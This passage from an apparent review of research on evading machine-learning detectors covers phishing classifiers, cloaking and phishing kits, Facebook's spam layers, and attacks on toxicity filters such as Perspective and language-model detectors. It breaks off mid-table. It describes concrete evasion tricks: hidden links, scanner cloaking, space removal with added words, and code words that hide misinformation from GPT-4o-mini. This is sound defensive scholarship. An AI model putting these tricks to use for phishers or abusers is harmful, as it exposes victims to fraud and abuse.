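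Montaruli and colleagues tested the attack on δPhish against the same three kinds of model, each with the HTML features alone and with all 57 features. They set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate. Before the attack, the six detectors caught between 72% and 97% of the 100 test pages. The hidden links from *SpacePhish* reduced this to between 33% and 96%. With feedback, the attacker got every page past every detector in about 30 queries.

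The attacker changed only the HTML, yet still evaded detectors that used address features. The first stage alone roughly halved the detection rate, and tuning the number of added elements caused most of the remaining drop. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of queries, but saw only yes-or-no answers and had a whole dictionary to search, whereas Montaruli and colleagues' attacker saw scores and had 16 changes designed for the features that these detectors use. A detector with different features might take many more queries to evade, or might resist the attack.

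### What each change costs

The ranking in *SpacePhish* reflects how hard it is to get access to the detector, but some page changes are also much harder than others. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* assigns each feature a cost based on how long it takes to change. A change that a phisher can make within a day counts as one unit, and one that takes several weeks counts as four. In the running example, fully correcting a suspicious set of link destinations would have a cost of 2. Making a new domain look long established would have a cost of 8, which is not feasible for a campaign that lasts a day or two.

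The study defines the *minimal evasion cost* of a detected page as

MEC(x) = the smallest total cost of turning x into some x′ that the detector labels legitimate

Here x is the page's list of features. The search tries the lowest-cost changes first, then combinations in order of increasing cost, until the detector's decision flips. It therefore finds the minimum cost for each page, up to a limit of 18 units. The simulated attacker can only move features towards their legitimate values. It can submit as many feature lists as needed but sees only the detector's decisions.

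The researchers applied this to a standard collection of 11,055 websites with 30 features each. The four kinds of model they trained classified between 92.7% and 96.5% of the test sites correctly. The median evasion cost was 2 for all four, so the more accurate models were no harder to evade on this measure. With the standard costs, three low-cost features accounted for more than 80% of the changes in successful evasions. For one of the models, these were the destinations of the page's links, its security certificate and where its forms send data. Limiting the attacker to 50 queries helped the defender only slightly.

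A simple theorem underlies the result. If a share α of the detected pages can pass after one change of the lowest possible cost, c, then at least that share has an evasion cost of c or less. When α is half or more, the median evasion cost can't exceed c. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't prove that every model is easy to evade, because α can differ between models. The evidence that a better model doesn't help comes from the four models in the experiment.

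The researchers then removed the features that were easy to change. Most of the eight they kept take weeks to change, such as a domain's age and traffic, but one was the security certificate, which a phisher can get free within a day. Nearly every successful evasion began with the certificate, so the median cost stayed at 2. Under stricter rules, where the phisher could not make the slowest features look fully legitimate, between 17% and 19% of detected pages could no longer be made to evade three of the four models. Those three models were less accurate, at about 90%. Logistic regression gained no protection, since the attacker could still get every page past it.

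The study calls its estimate conservative because a real phisher could also add reassuring content, which might cost even less. But the estimate can also be too low. The collection contains only lists of features, so the researchers could not build a page or check that one existed. If changing the links also changes three other features, as it may in the running example, the true cost is higher than 2. The order of the costs is more reliable than the exact figure. When the researchers doubled the costs of the low-cost features, the median also doubled, but the same three features remained the easiest way to evade detection.

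### How these detectors differ from products

The laboratory detectors use hand-written features with thresholds from 2014. They don't analyse a page's appearance, run its scripts or follow shortened addresses. A product that examines the page after it has loaded, as Chrome's filter does, would detect a form's real destination once the script had restored it. The experiments also leave out blocklists, server-side checks and user reports, and the detectors are not updated during an attack. Half of the pages in the Zenodo sample are phishing, whereas most pages a browser loads are harmless.

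Later detectors may hold up better. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) presents one that reads a page's HTML, and tests it on the altered pages from *SpacePhish*. Its performance dropped measurably on δPhish, but the researchers judge it robust overall. The test shows resistance only to old attacks, because nobody had adapted those pages to the new detector.

The experiments came closest to testing outside products in a competition organised by security companies, which provided eight detectors and ten phishing pages. These detectors also read only the HTML, and Yuan and colleagues didn't know how they worked. Adding 50 hidden links lowered the phishing scores by an average of 3.4%. Two detectors were more sensitive, and one page's score fell from 0.90 to 0.43 on both. Adding the large hidden page lowered the same two detectors' average scores from about 0.9 to 0.02. The averages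 for two others fell to about 0.5, while the remaining four gave the altered pages slightly higher scores than the originals.

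## How attackers evade detectors in practice

Researchers designed every attack in the phishing experiments so far, so they show what phishers could do but not what they usually do. At a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looked for evidence in a commercial phishing detector, Facebook's spam filter and a public evasion contest. Giovanni Apruzzese also led the *SpacePhish* experiments, but this team included staff from Meta and the security company Norton.

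The *gradient* in the title lists how much the detector's score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Miao and colleagues calculated gradients to attack Chrome's image classifier.

### Pages that a commercial detector could not place

A security company gave researchers data from a deep neural network phishing detector in daily use. In July 2022, about 9,000 pages scored so close to the detector's threshold that experts had to sort them by hand.

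*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a detector works. This is probably the same detector, since two Norton researchers worked on both papers. It compares a page's appearance with stored pages of well-known brands. If the page matches a brand's genuine site, the detector lets it through. If it closely resembles PayPal's login page but isn't that page, the detector labels it phishing. If it resembles no stored brand, the detector treats it as the harmless site of some unknown company. Pages between these extremes go into a queue for human analysts, and users can still open them while they wait for review.

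A phisher wants a page that looks like PayPal's to people but not to the software. Most of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the training data, and Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. In those cases the phisher may not have been trying to evade the detector.

Two researchers then examined 100 evasive phishing pages and tried to infer the trick behind each one. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts. The company's name appeared in an unusual style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and elements were cropped on 20. The company's name was missing from 16 pages, and the logo was missing from 13 and stretched on 11. Some pages combined several tricks. These tricks require an image editor but no knowledge of machine learning,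 and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that they are decades old.

The researchers could only guess at the phishers' intentions, because a blurry logo may be a deliberate disguise or just a bad copy. The company's sample was also limited to pages that had partly evaded the detector, since analysts received only those with middling scores. If a phisher had used optimisation to push a page's score far below the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues recommend, the detector would have labelled the page harmless and no analyst would have seen it. The sample is therefore likely to miss the most successful optimised attacks.

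### Facebook's layers and delays

Facebook's spam detection has four layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. Each layer mixes machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few items reach.

Monitoring account behaviour as well as message text makes many of the attacks in the research literature hard to carry out. Lowd and Meek's simplest word search, for example, requires about 3,000 test messages. An account that posted that many would attract attention whatever the messages said, and the spammer would lose it before learning much about the text classifier.

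Facebook's system combines evidence from several layers and delays its response. Suppose a spammer posts 50 versions of an advertisement on Monday and loses the account on Wednesday. The cause could be one of the versions, the link they all contained, the speed of posting or complaints from users. Apruzzese and colleagues call such a system "invisible" because attackers may receive no usable feedback and may not even know that a model was involved. Proofpoint's filter, by contrast, attached exact scores to each message. However, a delayed response can leave spam visible until the system acts.

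The team reports that only a small share of malicious actions get past the whole system, and that these take great effort. Outsiders can't check this because the system is closed, and the team included a Meta employee. Their claim fits Facebook's other published work. *Deep Entity Classification*, which describes how the company finds abusive accounts, lists hard-to-manipulate features as one requirement of a practical defence.

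### What the evasion contests rewarded

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition is an annual contest in which teams try to get harmful items past detectors. In the phishing part of the 2021 contest, teams had to evade a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing and web pages and used no optimisation algorithm.

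Among the leading teams, the third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners submitted last. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes, because saving queries can take a lot of human time. None of the 88 research papers they reviewed had measured that time. A phisher whose page will be blocklisted within a day might well prefer the faster method, even though it needs nearly twice as many queries.

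Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024), in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*, describe trying a trick in the 2022 contest that the top two teams had used in 2021. Those teams hid an encoded phishing page inside a harmless one, with a script that removed the harmless content and revealed the phishing page in the visitor's browser. The 2022 contest provided eight detectors and ten phishing pages. A team earned a point each time it brought a page's score on one detector below 0.1 while keeping the page's appearance the same to a visitor, for a maximum of 80 points.

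The old trick fooled only two of the eight detectors, earning 20 points. Scores from four others stayed between 0.43 and 0.99. The organisers had retrained the detectors on the previous year's entries, and new features may have made them more sensitive to scripts.

Gao and colleagues then stopped using a script and instead covered the harmless content with the phishing page, so that visitors saw only the phishing page while the detectors read both. With a university library's page as the harmless content, this fooled four detectors on all ten phishing pages. They then tried nine other popular sites, and one brought the first phishing page's score below 0.1 on all eight detectors. When they used that site for all ten phishing pages, more than 65 of the 80 scores fell below 0.1. Four pages failed the appearance check, so the team finished third with 46 points.

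The attackers in this contest could respond to the retrained detectors, unlike the spammer in Lowd and Meek's test of retraining. Retraining stopped the old trick but not a fairly simple variation on it. The contest was easier for the attackers than real phishing, though, because the detectors returned exact scores and judged only the page's code, with no blocklists or other defenses.

### Why nobody can prove that attackers only guess

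The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is stronger than the evidence supports. Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident caused by a gradient-based attack in the AI Incident Database, and no sign of one among the phishing pages they examined. But in their presentation, they answer the question "Do real attackers compute gradients?" with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

A page does not show whether its author optimised it to evade a detector. Slightly altered pixels could come from a gradient calculation, image compression or a poor screenshot. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore call for forensic methods that could recognise optimised attacks after they occur.

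The economic argument from *SpacePhish*, that most phishers prefer attacks that take little effort, is stronger than the lack of known cases. If a blurry logo gets past a detector, a phisher has no reason to extract the model and calculate gradients. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, thought the optimisation itself took few resources compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable pattern in common. If Berlin is right, optimisation could spread quickly once somebody builds and sells such a tool.

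Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence can be worthwhile even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because most attackers have limited knowledge. Such a defence would fail the white-box tests that researchers often use.

### Phishing that reached inboxes at five companies

Later field studies examined a wider range of attacks. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied emails that had passed every filter at five companies between January and October 2024. One company, a multinational travel software maker with more than 20,000 employees, also managed email security for the other four.

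The five companies received over 60 million emails a month, and their filters stopped 17% of them. Employees reported about 14,000 of the delivered emails each month as suspicious. Experts examined each reported email and found that 61.3% were spam, 35.0% were legitimate and 3.7% were malicious. Employees therefore reported about 500 malicious emails a month, or one in every 100,000 delivered. The true number was higher, because employees must have overlooked some.

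Over the ten months, the experts confirmed 5,181 malicious emails. About half contained no link or other web content, so a page classifier would have nothing to examine. Many of these were fraud attempts, such as an urgent request to reply about a bill falsely claimed to be overdue. Another 1,551 emails led to a working phishing page with a fake login form, and 1,137 of these imitated the login page of one of the five companies. That share may be misleadingly high, because employees probably recognise a fake of their own company's page more easily than other fakes.

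All the reported emails had passed the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks. The phishers had also prepared their domains in advance. The median phishing email arrived 24 days after its domain was registered and eight days after the site obtained its security certificate. Many filters treat new domains as suspicious, so waiting a few weeks may improve a site's reputation. In the cost study described earlier, making a new domain look long established was among the most expensive changes, but waiting costs little if the phisher plans ahead.

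Three of the techniques did target software that analyses content:

- At least 270 emails had many blank lines and then a long random text below the fraudulent request. This is much like the padding that spammers used in 2004.
- On 167 pages, a script slightly shifted all the colours, possibly to confuse detectors that compare a page's appearance with the original's. The script applied the same fixed shift every time, so the phisher had not calculated it for a particular page.
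- In 35 emails, the link was in a malformed QR code. Phone cameras ignored the error and opened the phishing page, but two of three leading email security products failed to find the link. Both companies have since corrected this. A QR code also moves the victim from a monitored work computer to a personal phone.

Attackers have since found other ways to make software and people read the same email differently, such as the invisible characters used in a 2026 campaign.

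Boulila and colleagues could not inspect the commercial filters, so they can't say which technique got a given email through. They also studied only emails that had passed the filters. If blocked phishing emails used the same techniques just as often, those techniques would do little to explain why some emails got through and others didn't.

### Cloaking

The most common technique in the study was *cloaking*, which means showing security software a harmless page and the victim the phishing page. For example, a mail filter may open the link in an email before delivering the message. If the visitor seems to be an automated scanner, the phisher's server returns an error message or redirects it to a well-known site. The filter finds nothing wrong and delivers the email. When the recipient later clicks the same link, the server shows them a fake login form.

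The server can decide which page to show based on the visitor's internet address, country or type of browser. Other checks run in the visitor's browser, where a script may wait for a mouse movement or ask the visitor to solve a puzzle. A phisher can also send the email at night with a link to a harmless page and replace that page in the morning.

Cloaking shows the scanner a harmless page, which the classifier correctly labels harmless. In every attack described so far, the classifier makes a mistake. The phisher doesn't need to know the classifier's features, weights or threshold, or to alter the phishing page. Retraining the classifier on disguised phishing pages can't help if the scanner never receives a phishing page.

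Phishers can use free services to help keep scanners off their pages. Turnstile, a service from the internet company Cloudflare, helps legitimate sites keep out automated visitors. Of the 1,267 emails that Boulila and colleagues linked to password-stealing pages, 943 (74.4%) led to a page behind Turnstile, and 314 (24.8%) led to one that used Google's equivalent, usually as a second check. In 47 cases, the victim had to enter a one-time code, which a scanner would not have because it came in a separate message.

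To study these pages, Boulila and colleagues had to build a crawler that passed for a person. It ran an ordinary Chrome browser on a physical laptop with a mobile internet connection and imitated mouse movements. They compared it with seven other open-source crawlers. Five of the eight failed Turnstile's test and would have missed the phishing page behind most of the password-stealing emails. The comparison did not include the commercial scanners at the five companies, so their failure rate is unknown.

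Defenders can make their crawlers resemble human visitors, though phishers can respond with stricter checks. Defenders can also analyse the page in the victim's own browser, as Chrome's local detector and PhishLang do, because the phisher has to show the real page there.

Companies that phishers imitate can sometimes also detect cloaked pages. Of the 1,137 emails that led to a copy of a company's login page, 339 (29.8%) led to one that loaded its logo or background from the real company's servers. Those requests appear in the company's records, so it can trace the fake page without a crawler.

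### The tools that phishers reuse

Many phishers use a *phishing kit* instead of writing their own cloaking software. A kit contains copies of login pages, code that sends stolen passwords to the phisher and, usually, a way to turn away scanners. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, examined the source code of 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023.

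| Evasion technique | Kits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Block listed internet addresses | 600 | 46% |
| Check the type of browser or crawler | 439 | 34% |
| Look up the visitor's internet provider and block some of them | 312 | 24% |
| Copy the site to a new random address | 140 | 11% |
| No evasion at all | 284 | 22% |

*Many kits combined several techniques. Counts from Ousat and colleagues.*

The phishing kits blocked IP addresses belonging to search engines, security companies, cloud services, universities and the private network services that researchers use to hide their location. One kit blocked any visitor whose internet provider had "University" in its name. Copying the phishing site to a random URL makes it harder to block by URL, but doesn't help once a blocklist includes the whole domain.

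Phishers also copied one another extensively. In 126 kits, the blocking files were identical, including their names, and 276 kits had code with exactly the same structure. Ousat and colleagues found no major change in evasion methods over the years. They argue that this makes phishing sites predictable, and that defenders could find many of them by looking for the shared code.

The kits look much less sophisticated than the phishing at the five companies. This may be because Boulila and colleagues selected emails that had beaten commercial filters, while Ousat and colleagues used kits that somebody had already found, and the better kits may still be undiscovered. The kits are also older. Turnstile appeared only in 2022, and the newest kits in the study, which came out in 2026, date from 2023. More than half of the kits came from a company's feed that covered three months, so the collection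 is better suited to showing how much phishers copy than how their methods changed.

Ousat and colleagues describe no component that adjusts a page to lower a classifier's score. But a phisher might adjust the page before packaging the kit, so the kit's code alone isn't enough to rule this out.

### Whether people notice

A blurred logo or a strange background may get a phishing page past a detector but make the victim suspicious. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 people in the United States in the summer of 2023. Each participant looked at screenshots of 15 pages, all for different well-known brands, and rated how likely each page was to be legitimate or phishing. All of them knew the study was about phishing.

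Every participant saw seven legitimate pages and eight phishing pages. Half of the participants saw only ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four that the researchers had altered and four real ones from the 100 evasive pages described above. All the altered pages had evaded a random forest detector built with code from *SpacePhish*. The detector caught 98% of unaltered phishing pages and flagged 4% of legitimate ones.

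| Phishing pages | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| New background image | 50% |
| Extra images at the bottom | 53% |
| Password visible as the user types | 56% |
| Real pages that evaded the commercial detector | 63% |
| Spelling mistakes | 85% |

*From Yuan and colleagues. Participants correctly identified 86% to 88% of the legitimate pages.*

People were only slightly better than chance at recognising ordinary phishing pages, even when they were looking for them. Three of the four alterations made no statistically significant difference, so a phisher could use them to get past the detector without clearly losing victims, but the study was too small to exclude a difference of several percentage points. Even large visual changes attracted little attention. Only three of the 89 comments that the researchers analysed about pages with a new background mentioned the background.

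Spelling mistakes were the exception, and 69 of the 93 comments on those pages mentioned them. The misspelling attacks on email filters that Kulal and colleagues tested are less useful if the mistakes warn most readers, although people may be more forgiving of mistakes in an email than on a bank's login page.

Participants also recognised the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages. The evasive tricks may have made them easier to spot, but these pages came from different phishers and covered only eight of the 15 brands. Many may simply have been poor copies. Draganovic and colleagues, who received hundreds of such pages from the company they studied, describe most of them as badly made.

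Participants who visited a brand's site at least occasionally were slightly worse at judging whether pages carrying its name were phishing. Yuan and colleagues suspect overconfidence is the reason. They regard their results as an upper limit on how well people detect phishing, because real victims don't expect it. But the screenshots did not show the web address, and seeing it might have helped some participants.

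Draganovic and colleagues tested people who had no such warning. They recruited 126 participants, mostly from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, for a "Website Content Perception Survey". The participants saw 18 real phishing pages that the commercial detector had not blocked, and two legitimate pages. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each one showed a popular brand's page. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. Even participants with a strong interest in computing were mostly fooled at first, though they grew more sceptical than the others in the second half.

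The most convincing pages came first, so the later scepticism could reflect either worse pages or growing suspicion. The question was also indirect, since somebody might agree that a screenshot shows a Netflix page without being willing to type a password into it. The ratings are more useful for comparing pages, and Draganovic and colleagues suggest that security companies use such comparisons to prioritise which of their detector's mistakes to correct, starting with the pages that also fool people.

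## Toxic comments and a public scoring service: Perspective

A comment filter usually has less evidence than a phishing filter, often little more than the words themselves. An abusive comment does its harm as soon as somebody reads it, so it doesn't need a link, a fake login page or a domain set up for the attack.

Perspective, the best-known detector of this kind, is a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in February 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1, typically within a tenth of a second. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Google and Jigsaw trained the model on millions of comments that panels of ten people had rated. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Perspective handled 500 million requests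 a day at its peak, and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

A score of 0.8 is the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, assuming that half of all comments are toxic, which is true of almost no real website. It does not mean that 80% of readers would object to the comment. Each site chooses its own threshold, so a comment can evade the detector on one site and be flagged on another.

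Websites had to apply to Jigsaw for access, but Jigsaw also ran a demonstration page where anyone could type a phrase and see its score. Perspective's scores were public by design, unlike Proofpoint's, which were leaked by accident. Someone could test versions of an insult on the demonstration page and post only one that received a low toxicity score, and the website would not see the failed attempts.

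### Nine sentences on the demonstration page

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, attacked Perspective within weeks of its launch, without access to the model or its training data. They took nine sample sentences from Perspective's website, on climate change, Brexit and the American election, and altered the insulting words by putting a dot between two letters, doubling or swapping letters, or adding spaces between letters. Separately, they added "not" to each original sentence to turn the insult into a denial.

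| Sentence | Original | Insult misspelled | "Not" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's stupid and wrong | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| They are stupid and ignorant with no class | 91% | 11% | 84% |
| They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts | 86% | 2% | 74% |

*Toxicity scores on 24 February 2017, from Hosseini and colleagues.*

Across all nine sentences, the originals scored between 79% and 91%, the misspelled insults between 2% and 20%, and the denials between 65% and 84%. Perspective rated every denial far more toxic than any misspelled insult. The score depended on whether the model recognised an insulting word, and very little on the sentence's meaning.

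A misspelling that worked in one sentence was likely to work in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of them, much as spammers compiled lists of good words. Finding these misspellings took some trial and error, because many random changes to toxic words failed to evade Perspective. Hosseini and colleagues do not report how many attempts failed, and a success rate can't be established from nine hand-picked sentences.

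Suggested defenses include training the model on misspelled insults, running a spelling checker before scoring, and temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly fail the toxicity check. Blocking would slow down an attacker who tests wordings on the website itself, but the attacker could avoid this by testing them on Perspective's demonstration page.

### Seven detectors and six changes

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested such changes on whole collections of comments. They rebuilt seven detectors from earlier research. Two use short sequences of characters as features and were trained on Wikipedia comments, 13,590 of them personal attacks and about 102,000 ordinary. The other five, four of which are neural networks, use whole words and were trained on three collections of tweets, the smallest of which had only 414 hateful examples.

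The attacks needed no queries. Two changed letters within words, by swapping two near the middle or replacing letters with similar-looking numbers. Two changed word boundaries, by splitting each word with a space or removing every space. The last two added 10 to 50 words to the end of the comment, either common English words or words typical of the harmless comments in the training data, which only a better-informed attacker would know.

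Gröndahl and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are hateful with the share of hateful comments that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches no hateful comments scores 0.

| Change | Character model | Character model, retrained | Word model | Word model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
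| Two letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Numbers for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Words from harmless comments added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

*F1 scores for hateful comments, from Gröndahl and colleagues. The character model is a logistic regression and the word model an LSTM.*

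The word models did worse because each has a fixed vocabulary and replaces anything outside it with an "unknown word" marker. Splitting "stupid" in two usually produces two unknown words. Removing all the spaces turns the whole comment into a single unknown word, so the model's decision depends only on whether unknown words were more common in hateful or harmless training comments.

A character model that uses three-character sequences breaks "stupid" into "stu", "tup", "upi" and "pid". Removing the spaces between words leaves all four intact, and the model loses only the sequences that included a space. If somebody writes "st.upid", "upi" and "pid" remain. Character models should therefore resist such changes better than word models. The size of the difference in the table is less certain, because the character models were trained only on Wikipedia and the word models only on Twitter.

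Using characters did not protect detectors against added words, which work for the same reason as good words in spam. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that a hate-speech detector should not let harmless words offset hateful ones, because a message that contains a threat is threatening however friendly the rest of it is. They suggest methods, such as keyword lists, that look only for signs of hate. Adding friendly words could not lower such a detector's score, but the detector would also wrongly flag people who quote or deny an insult, as Perspective already did.

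### Adding "love"

The attack in the paper's title removes all the spaces from a comment and adds the word "love". It reduced F1 scores to 0.01 or less for the five word-based models and to 0.52 and 0.55 for the two character-based models.

Removing the spaces caused most of the damage. Even without adding "love", it brought the word models down to 0.01 or less and the character models to 0.54 and 0.56. The extra word is added in case a detector has learned to treat unknown words as hateful.

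Google had meanwhile improved Perspective. When Gröndahl and colleagues repeated the nine misspelled sentences from 2017, the scores had risen to between 0.38 and 0.94. The "love" attack brought all nine to between 0.15 and 0.37, below the 0.40 mark under which Perspective described comments as unlikely to be considered toxic. Gröndahl and colleagues did not test Perspective on comments with the spaces removed but without "love" added, so it is unclear how much the word contributed. They also did not test the altered comments on readers, although they concede that removing the spaces makes a comment noticeably harder to read.

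Jigsaw released another model in 2022. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) introduced a new test built from kinds of toxic language that detectors had tended to miss. The updated service still did poorly on several of them.

### What retraining repaired

Gröndahl and colleagues defended the seven detectors by adding an altered copy of every comment to the training data. This restored most of the performance lost to misspellings and added words. It worked especially well against numbers in place of letters, because the attack always replaced a given letter with the same number. A normalisation step that turns the numbers back into letters might work as well without retraining.

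Retraining could not help the word models handle comments with the spaces removed, because each run-together comment is a single "word" that the model has never seen. A simple remedy for the character models is to delete all spaces from both the training data and incoming comments. This lowered their F1 scores by no more than 0.03 and made them immune to any change in spacing.

Retraining made one detector worse. It sorts tweets into hateful, merely offensive and harmless. Before retraining, adding harmless words had barely affected it, probably because most of its training tweets were offensive and harmless words do not make a tweet look offensive. After retraining on tweets with harmless words added, its score under that attack fell from 0.45 to 0.30. In all these tests, the attacker kept using the same changes that the detector had just been trained on.

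### Disputed labels

People often disagree about whether a comment is hateful, though they largely agree on what phishing is. Each two-class detector did badly on collections other than the one it was trained on. For example, the character model in the table averaged an F1 score of 0.86 over both classes on Wikipedia comments, but between 0.24 and 0.50 on the tweets. When Gröndahl and colleagues retrained the different types of model on the same collection, all performed about equally well, so the choice of comments and labels mattered more than the type of model.

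They also tested five of the detectors on tweets that people had labelled offensive but not hateful. Four classified only 23% to 40% of these correctly. The fifth got 89% right, but this was because over 40% of the words were unknown to it and it had learned to treat unknown words as harmless. Perspective had similar trouble with swearing. Adding a common swear word to "I love you" raised its toxicity score from 0.02 to 0.77.

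Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw defined toxicity in two different ways. Its public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions to the people who rated the training comments required only one of the two. Jigsaw did not publish who these raters were, although raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect how they label doubtful cases. Disagreement over what counts as toxic affects attack success rates, because a comment that passes the detector is an evasion only if it was hateful in the first place.

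Whether a comment is toxic can also depend on who is speaking. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group among themselves without hostility, and people who argue against hate speech often quote it. Perspective scores text without information about its author, its audience or what it replies to. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flagged reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, and missed implied hate.

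### Whom false positives silence

In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) traces such errors to the training data. Most training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, and raters had mostly labelled them correctly, but the model learned to treat the identity words themselves as a sign of toxicity.

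Later research found that Perspective also flagged African-American English and posts by and about LGBTQ people too often. These false positives fall disproportionately on people whom hate speech targets. If a website lowers its threshold to catch misspelled abuse, it will probably remove more harmless comments from these groups than from others.

Whether Perspective misses an insult depends on the language. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so an abuser could evade it by switching languages.

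### Ordinary users who evade moderation

People also disguise words in posts that are not hateful. *Algospeak* is the practice of respelling or replacing words so that people understand a post but moderation software does not. In *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators, who tried to anticipate how TikTok's software would read a video and disguised words to avoid restrictions they considered unjust, while keeping the video easy for their audience to find. Examples of algospeak include "le$bean" for "lesbian", from a companion paper by Klug, Steen and Yurechko, and "unalive" for "dead" and "seggsy" for "sexy", from *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024).

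These users get much poorer feedback than visitors to Perspective's demonstration page. They learn from a removal that a post broke some rule, but usually not which word was responsible. Sometimes the feedback is quick. In *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs*, an article on journalism.co.uk, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says that TikTok has flagged some of the broadcaster's videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately.

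*Shadowbanning*, where a platform quietly shows a post to fewer people, is harder to interpret. A creator sees views fall, but the cause might be the software, the time of day or a dull video. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) points out that some creators depend on the platform for their income, so the loss can be serious. Platforms refuse to explain how their recommendation systems work because they fear that spammers would exploit the explanation. The digital rights group EFF rejects this reasoning, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle.

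With so little information, users act on what they believe about the software. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao studied captions from more than 200,000 film summaries on 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels and described the altered words as a response to the moderation that creators perceive. Some of the words creators disguise may never have triggered a filter. Interviews and captions show how people try to evade moderation, but not how often they succeed.

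### Respellings and code words

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) measured how well disguised text evades language models used as detectors. The researchers used COVID-19 misinformation instead of hate speech because it is easier to establish what is true. They wrote 20 false sentences that GPT-4o recognised as misinformation, then disguised each one in seven ways and at five levels, changing from about 10% to about 50% of the words. They asked seven language models whether each of the 700 results contained misinformation. In a second test, the models stood in for human readers and had to recover the original words.

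Replacing an average of 2.7 words per sentence with code words was enough to hide half of the sentences from GPT-4o-mini. Paraphrasing had to change an average of 4.4 words per sentence to do the same. Misspelling, which defeated Perspective in 2017, was much less effective against the language model, which still caught over 80% of the sentences when about half of the words were misspelled.

GPT-4o-mini could recover the original word only 40% of the time after a single code-word replacement. Misspelled words remained recognisable throughout. Deutsche Welle staff similarly prefer symbols, numbers and asterisks to euphemisms for their human audience, because a euphemism may be familiar only to speakers of one language or members of one group.

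However, a language model is an imperfect substitute for these readers. Fillies and colleagues required it to reproduce the original almost exactly, while a person may get the point without knowing the exact word. People who have used a code together for months will also understand it far better than the test suggests. A group with its own vocabulary can therefore hide more than someone who wants everyone to understand, at least until examples of the code enter a detector's training data.

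### Rewriting a post before scoring it

Newer hate-speech classifiers remained vulnerable to changes to the text that most readers would miss. In a 2024 test by Aggarwal and Vishwakarma, look-alike letters and invisible characters reduced the accuracy of a classifier based on ALBERT, a small language model, from 91.8% to 13.1%. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites this result and proposes a defence against many kinds of change at once.

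An attacker must keep the meaning of a post, so the defender can ask a language model to write several new versions with the same meaning. The detector scores the original and all the new versions, and compares the average with the threshold:

average = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_N) / (N + 1)

Here p₀ is the score of the post as it arrived, and p₁ to p_N are the scores of the N rewritten versions. Suppose a disguised insult scores 0.30 and the threshold is 0.50. If four rewritten versions without the disguise score 0.80, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85, the average of all five scores is 0.68, and the detector flags the post.

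Chai and colleagues also derive a minimum for the probability of a correct decision:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1) δ²]

In this formula, σ² is the variance of the scores and δ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2, nine rewritten versions guarantee at least 90%. The guarantee holds only if the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold and the scores vary independently. Independence is doubtful, because all the versions come from the same post. If the language model copies a misleading phrase into every version, or softens the abuse each time, more versions will not help much.

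They tested the defence on collections of hate speech, extremist posts and rumours. The detailed results below are for the rumour collection, which has 6,425 tweets. The hate-speech collection has only 998 comments, of which they used 100 for testing.

| Detector | Letters changed | Synonyms | Rephrased by a language model | Mixed changes |
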